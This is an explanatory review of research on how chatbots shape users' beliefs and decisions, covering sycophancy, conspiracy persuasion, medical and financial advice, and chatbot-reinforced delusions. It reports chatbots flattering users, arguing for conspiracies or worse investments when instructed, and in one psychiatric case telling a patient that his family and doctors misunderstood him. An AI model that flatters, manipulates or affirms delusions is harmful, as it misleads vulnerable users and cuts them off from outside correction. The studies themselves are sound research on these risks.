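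The employee has the same problem when she types "signs my manager wants me to quit". In a study of Google searches, Leung and Urminsky asked people to consider beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their minds, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Changing the answers worked too. When 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability, those given deliberately broad answers viewed ageing more favourably than those given narrow ones, and found the answers just as useful and relevant.

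Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, found a related problem among people choosing tickets for events in New York. Those who could only chat searched for the kinds of event they already had in mind, because they had no menu showing them others. They spent longer searching, and those who had both chat and a menu valued their chosen event about 22% more. Newer AI models did not help. People who already knew which artist or team they wanted did equally well with chat, so the menu mattered mainly to people who were exploring. This study was about entertainment, but a worried employee is also exploring. If it hasn't occurred to her that the manager might be under pressure from someone else, she won't ask about it, whereas her sister might bring it up without being asked.

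Researchers often call this narrowing an "echo chamber", but in Nguyen's terms most of it is closer to an epistemic bubble, because people don't come across the other side. One of Rathje and colleagues' results is nearer to a true echo chamber. Participants saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, which gave them a reason to dismiss whatever the disagreeable one told them.

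### When ordinary chatbots moderate people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best evidence that a chatbot can side with its users without pushing them further towards what they already favour. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or whether to support a policy. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and behaved much like ChatGPT.

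Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were on average about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Both sides moved towards the middle, although most of the arguments they heard supported their original leaning. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

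The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser can tell people things they hadn't considered, including objections. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved more towards the middle when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments and more objective facts. They also suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, as the employee in the Bayes example would if she knew the rates. People who used AI at least weekly moved towards the middle more than others, which fits this idea, though frequent users might simply pay more attention to what a chatbot tells them.

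This discounting had a limit. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning, 77% of its points supported them, up from 62%, and the movement towards the middle almost disappeared. But even this version did not drive people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. People also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with the preference for agreeable chatbots that Cheng and Rathje found. People may like agreement only up to a point, though. Cheng and Rathje offered them a choice between support and opposition, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already supportive chatbot with an even more supportive one.

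### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also persuade people to give up strongly held beliefs. The best-known evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), for which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs nearly immune to evidence because they seemed to meet emotional needs.

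*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes the procedure and rebuilds the experiment to demonstrate a piece of research software. Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed. A language model summarised it, and they rated how strongly they believed the summary. They then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot whose instructions the researchers had tailored to that person's theory. For example, if someone cited the way the towers fell as evidence that the American government had arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001, the chatbot could respond to that point, which a general leaflet might not have covered.

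Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average compared with a group that talked to the chatbot about something unrelated, and the drop had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so most still thought their theory was more likely true than false, though they were less sure of it. A professional fact-checker judged almost all of a sample of the chatbot's claims to be true.

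Later experiments help explain why this worked. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the chatbot's instructions and found that it stopped being persuasive when they told it not to use factual evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025) found that people were persuaded even when they thought they were talking to a person. Together with Cheng and colleagues' Study 2b, these results suggest that people respond mainly to the content of a reply, whether it supports or challenges them.

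A chatbot's ability to change beliefs can also do harm. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot was instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. This is reassuring about honest chatbots, but users can't easily tell what instructions a chatbot has received.

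The debunking results are also a poor guide to what happens when people choose their own chatbots and questions. The researchers told the chatbot to argue against the believers' views, and the believers had agreed to take part in a study. Someone convinced that the moon landings were faked may never ask a chatbot for arguments against that belief. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them.

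A chatbot would also have few facts with which to change the employee's mind about her quarrel. It can rebut a claim about the towers because engineers have published a great deal about how they fell, but nobody has published an account of what happened in her manager's office on Tuesday.

### Why the results differ

The biggest difference between the experiments is what the researchers told the chatbot to do:

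| Experiment | Chatbot's instructions | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Endorse the user | A chatbot that criticised | Surer of being right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Affirm the user | Talk about pets | More extreme and surer |
| Rathje and colleagues | None | Talk about pets | No effect on political attitudes |
| Batista and Griffiths | None about choosing examples | Random examples | Surer, and rarely right |
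| Conlon and Schwardmann | Behave much like ChatGPT | No conversation | Opposed choices closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Build the user's confidence | No conversation | No significant change |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Argue against the user | An unrelated conversation | Less sure of the conspiracy |

Rathje and colleagues, like Costello's group in 2026, obtained opposite effects from the same model by changing its instructions. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether chatbots in general entrench or correct beliefs. An adviser told to object is also no more informative than one told to agree. If it would have objected whether the employee was right or wrong, then by Bayes' rule its objection alone should leave her confidence at 50%. She can learn only from its reasons, and only if she can judge them.

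The results for ordinary chatbots are harder to reconcile. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with no conversation, so it could help just by mentioning something new. Batista and Griffiths compared theirs with a fair sample of the evidence, which is a much higher standard. An ordinary chatbot could therefore be much worse than a good adviser and still be better than thinking alone.

The topic also matters, because a chatbot relies more on the user's account in a quarrel than in a question about shares, and the user has more reason to want a particular answer. Cheng and colleagues' live chat is the closest of these experiments to the employee's situation, and they report that their agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial ones did. But they did not compare using the chatbot with thinking alone, and none of these experiments compared a chatbot with the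 user's own friends.

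## Whether decisions turn out better or worse

Experiments on beliefs don't show whether chatbots help people decide well, because someone can become surer of a belief and never act on it, or make a good decision for bad reasons. Fewer researchers have studied decisions, and their results differ a good deal, partly because people use chatbots for problems as different as headaches and pensions.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

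Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, ran the experiment closest to the choice between asking a chatbot and asking people. They showed about 300 managers and executives a recent price chart for shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which had risen steeply, and asked each of them to forecast the price a month later. They then randomly assigned some to discuss the question in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports the results:

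| | Talked to peers | Consulted ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Down about $2.20 | Up about $5.11 |
| Forecasts with decimals, a sign of overconfidence | Fewer | More |
| Error, compared with their own first forecasts | Smaller | Larger |

This is thin evidence about accuracy, because the researchers judged every forecast against the same price. The two groups began with similar forecasts. Going by the averages, the peer group would end up more accurate only if the price finished less than about $1.50 above those first forecasts. If Nvidia's stock had done better that month, the same conversations could have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. A better test of accuracy would need forecasts for many companies, since adding more executives would still leave only one price to check against.

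The experiment is better evidence about confidence, because each executive's choice of a precise or round number is a separate observation that doesn't depend on what Nvidia did next. But decimals are a crude measure of confidence, since people may have copied figures with decimals from ChatGPT, and a group trying to agree may settle on a round number.

Discussion can also make forecasts more accurate when none of the participants knows anything about Nvidia. Suppose one executive expects $130, another expects $150, and they settle on $140. If the price turns out to be $138, their errors shrink from $8 and $12 to $2 each. If it turns out to be $125, their average error is $15 both before and after the discussion. Settling on the midpoint never increases the average error, and it reduces it whenever the actual price lies between the two forecasts. ChatGPT might also have brought its users'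 forecasts closer together, but apparently around a figure that was too high.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extrapolated from the past rise and that its detailed answers impressed the executives. Research by the finance professor Clifton Green and others, summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), supports the first explanation. They found that language models asked to rank shares relied heavily on past returns, and that rewording the request only modestly reduced this. The version of ChatGPT the executives used had no live market data, which many chatbots now have.

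*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* reports that people who saw a model's input on reasoning problems gave more correct answers, but their overconfidence more than doubled. People who get advice like this are therefore less able to tell when they are wrong.

The researchers recommend consulting AI and then debating its answer with colleagues. This is sensible, but none of the executives did both, so the experiment can't show whether it works.

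### Three kinds of decision

An employee who is thinking of resigning has to answer several questions, and a good adviser on one may be a poor adviser on another:

| Kind of question | Her version of it | How anyone could tell whether the advice was good |
|---|---|---|
| It has an answer that someone can check | How long could I live on my savings? | Do the sums, or wait and see |
| It turns on knowing the person | Would I be happier if I left? | Ask her in a year, though she can't know how staying would have gone |
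| It involves someone else's interests | Is it fair to leave my colleague with my work? | Ask the colleague as well |

Most real decisions involve all three, but most of the trials cover only one. The effects are largest and clearest for questions with checkable answers, partly because researchers can score those answers.

### Judging symptoms with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford trial, compared AI alone, people alone and the two together. The 1,298 participants, all British adults, read descriptions of a patient with symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant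 conditions.

Some participants used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full written cases directly to the models.

| | AI alone | People using the same AI | People using their usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|
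| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | At most 34.5% | Somewhat under half |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | At most 44.2% | About the same as people using AI |

The people using AI were worse than the others at working out what might be wrong, and no better at deciding what to do about it.

Information went missing in both directions between participants and the models. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they had the whole case. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out something important, and only seven of those 16 people added details later. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

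People also often left a model's correct suggestions out of their final answer. When a model named a relevant condition, the person also named one in at most about half of the conversations. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. People then listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones from the models' suggestions. One person explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

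The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

One participant handled the problem well by holding back some of the symptoms and using them to test the conditions the model suggested. An employee could do the same by asking what might explain her manager's behaviour before mentioning the email that she thinks settles the question. If the model's explanation also accounts for the email, that is some evidence for it, because the model hadn't seen the email when it gave the explanation.

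The trial doesn't show whether a relative would have done better, since few participants seem to have consulted one. A relative may know much less medicine than GPT-4o, but one who is in the room can see that the patient is confused or can't bear the light, even if the patient doesn't mention it.

Companies have released far more capable models since Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. But the older models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the facts, so greater medical knowledge could not have fixed most of the problem, though asking users better questions might have. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests based on written cases skip the stage where a patient's vague worry becomes a clear question. It proposes checking whether a model asks for the key facts first and corrects unsafe plans.

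ChatGPT Health, a newer product, often recommended the wrong level of care even when tested without patients. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

Training seems to make a large difference to how much people gain from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed difficult cases, half of them with an AI model. The students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, 85.3% of those with the model were right and none of those without it. Medical students probably gained so much more than the public because they know which details to pass on and can recognise a plausible answer.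 This fits resource multiplication, the theory that people who already have advantages get more from a new one.

Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using AI diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

### Advice about money

The evidence on personal finance is more favourable to chatbots. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, wanted to know what would happen to ordinary people who followed a chatbot's advice for the whole of their lives. They couldn't wait that long, so they simulated it:

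1. They built a model of American working life, including pay, job losses, taxes and returns on savings.
2. They asked 1,000 adults to describe their finances to an AI model in their own words and ask it for advice.
3. For each simulated person at each age, they picked a message from someone with a similar age, income and job status, put in the simulated person's own figures and sent it to GPT-5.2.
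4. They turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest, moved the simulated person on by a year, and repeated the process.

*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes a simulation in which almost everyone over 30 built up a useful reserve of savings, and more than 99% invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds. They also took less risk as they got older. Economists generally recommend all of this, but most of the 1,000 adults studied were not actually doing it, and around 40% had less than $10,000 in savings.

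The chatbot also raised things people had not asked about. About 6% of the messages mentioned keeping money within easy reach, but 83% of the replies did. A relative who knows little about saving might not have thought of that.

Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, told Blumberg that AI is better than the way many people make financial decisions, "such as talking to friends and family". The study didn't test this, though he may be right. It compared what a chatbot recommends with what people do, and most people save less than anyone would recommend. The employee's sister might also tell her to save more and avoid cryptocurrency, and a simulated employee who followed that advice every year for four decades would probably also retire with more money than the real one. A fairer test would be to collect advice from the friends and relatives of the same 1,000 people and run it through the same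 simulation.

The advice was weakest when simulated people lost their jobs, which is when the employee would need it most. The chatbot told them to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings to live on. Choukhmane and colleagues got better results with a detailed message that a finance professor might write, but few people write like that. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey quotes a typical question that asks only where to invest "starting with $50".

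Differences between users added up over a lifetime. Simulations based on messages from people with little financial knowledge produced about $50,000 less wealth by age 60, and those from people who had never used AI for financial advice produced almost $100,000 less. Women's messages also led to advice that left them with less wealth. About two-thirds of the gap between men and women in recommended shareholdings came from differences in what they wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers labelled the same message as coming from a man or a woman.

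Andrew Lo, who teaches finance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is less impressed. In Woods (2026), *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, he considers whether these models "have our back" and answers "no, not yet". He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. MIT IDE's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes a chatbot that he and two colleagues built to correct people's mistaken ideas about money, with promising results.

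### When the chatbot recommends the wrong thing

Even when advice is good on average, some people get bad advice, and a persuasive adviser increases the effect of both good and bad advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured this with a choice that has a right answer. Participants decided how much to invest regularly in a fictional share index, then chose between two funds that followed it. One charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end.

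The choice looks like a matter of taste, but it isn't. If someone invests x each time, and a fund charges a fee b on each purchase and takes a share a at the end, what she receives is proportional to:

(x − b)(1 − a)

Suppose two funds track the same index. Fund A charges $1 per purchase and 3% at the end, while fund B charges $4 per purchase and 1% at the end. Fund A is better for someone who invests $100 at a time, because before any change in the index each purchase leaves $96 in A (99 × 0.97) and $95 in B (96 × 0.99). Fund B is better for someone who invests $500 at a time, because each purchase leaves $484 in A and $491 in B. A rise or fall in the index changes both amounts by the same percentage, so it doesn't affect which fund is better.

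The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) reports on research with 3,700 participants in total. Some chose a fund without advice, while others first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or to another participant acting as an adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. About 64% of people chose the better fund without advice, compared with 87% when the chatbot promoted it and 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The human advisers, who earned a commission if they succeeded, shifted choices in the same directions but by less. Those who worked as financial advisers had more influence than the others, but still less than the chatbot.

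These results make it possible to work out how accurate a chatbot would have to be before consulting it helped. In the paper's more exact figures, correct advice raised the share choosing well by 23.6 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 29.3. If the chatbot recommends the better fund with probability q, the average change is:

23.6q − 29.3(1 − q)

The average change is zero when q is about 0.55, and the table gives it for other values. The human column is approximate because it comes from subtracting the published gaps between people and a second version of the chatbot, which had nearly the same effects as the first.

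| How often the adviser recommends the better fund | Change with the chatbot | Change with a human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +18 points | +11 points |
| 70% | +8 points | +5 points |
| 50% | −3 points | −1 point |
| 30% | −13 points | −7 points |

People are more likely to listen to a chatbot than to a friend. If both are right 90% of the time, this makes people better off with the chatbot, but if both are right only 30% of the time, it makes them worse off. The better-check view therefore holds only if chatbots are accurate as well as convincing, and the employee can't judge a chatbot's accuracy by how convincing she finds it.

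Knowing more about money did not reliably protect people from bad advice. Participants who made larger investments tended to be more financially literate, and over 87% of them chose correctly without advice. Misleading advice from the chatbot reduced that share to less than half. The second version of the chatbot, presented as coming from the participant's bank, was just as persuasive, even though participants were warned that the bank could profit from their choice.

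Greubel and colleagues told the chatbot what to recommend, so they did not test how often an ordinary chatbot would be right. The human advisers were also strangers paid on commission, whereas a relative who knew nothing about funds would probably say so.

### Decisions that turn on knowing the person

The best evidence on everyday personal advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about their hobbies.

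Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions from it. These are self-reports, and someone who had tried a breathing exercise once could easily say yes, so the difference of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 75.6%.

People didn't seem to be much more careful when more was at risk. More than 60% said they had followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice they got. Someone who has already made up her mind may report "following" advice that agreed with her, so these figures don't show how many decisions the chatbot changed.

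The advice did not improve people's well-being any more than talking about hobbies did. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight afterwards, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later. Symptoms of depression and anxiety worsened at similar rates in both groups, so there was no sign of harm. The researchers had added a filter that replaced harmful replies. Without it, about 1% of participants would have seen one.

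This result does not show that the advice was bad. One conversation is a small part of what happens to someone in three weeks, and a good decision can make someone unhappy for longer than that. If the chatbot persuaded the employee to have a difficult talk with her manager, she might feel worse for a month and be glad of it in a year. The study also had no group that talked to a friend or anyone else, so it is unclear whether 20 minutes with a sister would have done any more for people's well-being three weeks later.

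Knowing something about the person helped a little. Luettgau and colleagues gave some of the chatbots the user's questionnaire answers and details of the problem. The share who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and users given these chatbots reported slightly higher well-being at the end than other chatbot users. They still did no better than the hobby group. A questionnaire reveals much less about someone than a close friend knows, but the direction of the result supports the idea that advisers who know more about a person give more usable advice.

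Another way to assess advice is to have people judge it. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline, and compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with two comments that the forum's users had rated highly. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers, and they didn't know who had written which reply.

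The judges ranked the AI replies above even the top-voted comments. The gap grew when they considered what would help most over several months, which suggests that chatbots offer more than instant comfort. Judges often recognised that the replies were written by AI and still preferred them. They rated GPT-4o slightly above the newer GPT-5 on almost everything, so a model that scores better on general tests doesn't necessarily give better advice.

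Length may account for some of this. In a follow-up study, the top-voted human comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. An AI model also edited the human comments in two ways. A new set of judges ranked the version that grew to an average of 317 words best overall, and the one that stayed at about 120 words last. The two versions differed in other ways, so length can't be the whole explanation, but people who are asked to judge advice may reward thoroughness more than people who have to follow it do.

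Nobody in the study followed the advice, so the rankings show only what sounded helpful to professionals. The human advice also came from strangers, who may give less helpful advice than a friend who has repeatedly seen the person give up new routines.

### Decisions that affect someone else

When a decision affects other people, the chatbot user's satisfaction is an especially poor test of it, because she can be happy with a decision that is unfair to them. Users liked the agreeable chatbots that made them less willing to repair a quarrel, and no one asked the other people in those quarrels what they thought.

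*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports the one experiment that compared a chatbot, a person and no adviser on a decision of this kind. Participants decided how much real money to donate after talking to an AI adviser, another person or no one. The AI offered more facts and more often gave an opinion with reasons, and participants found it more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But donations did not differ between the three groups.

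People who find advice convincing evidently don't always act on it, which makes the ratings in other studies look weaker as evidence about decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the fund experiment, where advice changed what many people did. The results may differ because most participants had no settled view about which fund was cheaper, whereas people tend to know roughly how generous they are. The donation experiment also gave no one a reason to resent the recipient, and someone who has a reason may be easier to sway, such as an employee deciding how much notice to give a manager she is angry with.

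Researchers also have no agreed way to score such decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann had people divide money with someone else and asked how certain each person was that the amount was the best decision "given your preferences". That question is a reasonable measure of confidence, but it leaves out the recipient. A better measure would include a rating from the recipient, or from a judge who had heard both sides.

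Friends and family have an advantage on these questions, regardless of how wise they are, because the decision often affects them. If the employee asks her sister whether to resign without another job, her sister can say that she won't be able to lend her the rent this time.

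## Delusions and the loss of outside correction

A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. If chatbots displace a check that only other people can give, the harm should be easiest to see in heavy users who become delusional, because nobody else gets the chance to correct them. The published cases only partly fit this prediction. Some of these users lost touch with other people, but others ignored relatives and doctors who objected.

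### A patient whose partner took him to hospital

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took a large dose of magic mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that it should be studied because of its link to AI. He had long, intense conversations about this with ChatGPT. It advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that he might be at the frontier of human consciousness.

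His partner and a friend were worried and went with him to an emergency department. Doctors prescribed an antipsychotic, which he refused, partly because of what ChatGPT had told him. When he asked it what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking on himself. When he asked why he was in hospital, it said that his state could look like mania "from the outside, without the full context of your inner awakening". The doctors detained him under mental health law. Over two weeks on a ward, with medication, therapy and a care plan that ruled out ChatGPT, his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he stopped the medication and still recovered.

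Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause, and say they can't tell whether the chatbot contributed. The case is still useful for judging the displacement view, because this man had people to correct him. He wrote afterwards that he had started "ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors". The chatbot had given him a reason to ignore them by telling him they were alarmed because they didn't understand him. In Nguyen's terms, this is closer to an echo chamber than to an epistemic bubble.

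His partner and friend helped him even though they didn't persuade him. They noticed that he had changed, went with him to hospital and told the doctors about the chatbot, and his family limited his use of his laptop. In a case this severe, having somebody close enough to see that a person has stopped sleeping may matter more than hearing other people's opinions, the loss of which is the displacement view's main concern.

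Relatives can't respond to chatbot conversations they don't know about. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital sleepless, confused and hearing voices. When they took away her phone, they found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause of her symptoms.

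The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant, comes closest to what the displacement view predicts. He began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

### How agreement and isolation could feed each other

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Dohnány and colleagues argue in *Technological folie à deux* that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, trained on human ratings that favor agreement, supports it. The user becomes more certain and writes the next message with more conviction. The chatbot bases its replies on the whole conversation, so its next answer goes further too.

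This could be worse for people with mental illness because of how they revise their beliefs and because of isolation. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from very little evidence, which psychiatrists call "jumping to conclusions", so a few supportive replies might affect them more than they would affect someone else. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject him, and then has fewer conversations in which another person might question his beliefs. Isolated people also tend to use chatbots for longer, so isolation could be both a cause and a result of heavy use.

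Dohnány and colleagues tested the first half of this account in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user whose team had not invited him to lunch, and another copy played the chatbot. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. But the researchers had told the first copy how paranoid to be and had given the second one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia. The simulation shows that two copies of a language model can make each other's messages more paranoid. It included no friends or relatives, so it could not test the part about isolation. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their proposal speculative and say they don't know how common such loops are.

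### A rational user who spirals

It would be natural to assume that only someone who reasons badly could be caught in such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to test this assumption. Their imaginary user follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She is trying to work out whether, for example, vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

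1. The user states a view, which she picks in proportion to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot tells her about one of them. An impartial reply reports one at random, honestly. A sycophantic reply gives whatever will most strengthen the view she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
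4. She revises her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophancy parameter, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. At 0 the chatbot is always impartial, and at 1 it always supports the user. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put leading models at roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

Each reply multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts undecided will be more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous once she has received 12 more replies for that view than against it, because 1.5 to the 12th power gives odds of about 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. With an impartial chatbot, spirals almost never happened. Spirals were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic,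 half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood. The other half became equally sure of the truth, because they had happened to lean that way early on.

Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false makes spirals rarer but does not prevent them, since it can still choose which true fact to mention. The chance that a reply supports the user's stated view follows from the figures above:

| Type of reply | When she states the true view | When she states the false view |
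|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 84% | 64% |
| Sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 100% |

A chatbot limited to true facts supports a user's false view unless both facts point to the truth. Both do so 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), which leaves the 64%. The user will therefore hear more true facts for the false view than against it.

Chandra and colleagues also tried warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. In this version, she estimates from its replies how often it is sycophantic and discounts them accordingly. Spirals became much rarer, but when the rate of sycophancy, π, was between 0.1 and 0.5, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates they became less common, because constant agreement is easy to spot. Limiting the chatbot to true facts as well did not remove the problem. Warned users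 were more likely to be misled by a chatbot that selected true facts than by one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued.

The model shows that spirals are possible, but it can't show how often they happen. Its user starts out undecided, whereas most people would think it very unlikely that they are trapped in a false universe. If she began by giving the false view a 1 in 1,000 chance, she would need a lead of 29 replies instead of 12, and she would rarely state that view. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger starting belief in the truth makes spirals less common.

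### What other people would add to the model

The model's biggest omission is other people. The user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, so the model assumes the isolation that the displacement view has to explain. Chandra and colleagues list withdrawal from friends and family among the model's omissions.

A rough calculation suggests how much other people could matter. The friend in the earlier Bayes example agrees with the employee 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. An objection from that friend divides the odds that she is right by 3.5, which cancels about three of the chatbot's replies. If four independent friends all objected, a user who was 99% sure would become about 40% sure. Another evening with the chatbot could soon restore her earlier confidence, so a single frank conversation might not be enough.

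The calculation also assumes that she takes the objections at face value, which someone in an echo chamber would not. Outside correction can therefore fail because she stops asking anyone, as the displacement view holds, or because she asks but no longer believes the answer. Shah and Morrin's patient is an example of the second.

### Separating the chatbot's influence from the user's

Chat records can show whether a chatbot contributes to a delusion or only repeats it. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected records from 19 people, some of them through a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The researchers left out records with no sign of delusion, so the sample can't show how common delusions are among users.

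*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used about 390,000 messages from these records to test whether the user drives the delusion and the chatbot merely echoes it, or whether each influences the other. Software classified 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The chatbot's earlier messages helped to predict the user's next one, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted, and the two-way explanation fitted the records much better.

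In the two-way model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with time. The half-life in the table is the number of turns before a message loses half its influence. The last column converts the average influence during the conversations into odds.

| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
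| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 times |
| User on own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 times |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect on what it said. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it, apparently because it keeps its replies consistent with what it has already written. Sycophancy therefore only partly explains why a chatbot endorses delusions. If the user begins to have doubts, the chatbot may bring the delusion up again.

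This is better evidence of influence than a collection of alarming quotations, but it isn't proof. If a user becomes more manic over a night, the chatbot's reply may reflect a change in tone that the software's yes-or-no label misses. The reply would then predict the user's next message without having caused it. The labels were also imperfect, since about a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional did not seem delusional to most human raters. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could establish cause, and that running one would be unethical.

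The records also cover only the user's conversations with the chatbot. If a user's brother argued with him over dinner, the researchers would see at most a change in what he typed afterwards. The study supports Dohnány and colleagues' claim that user and chatbot reinforce each other, but it therefore cannot test their claim about isolation.

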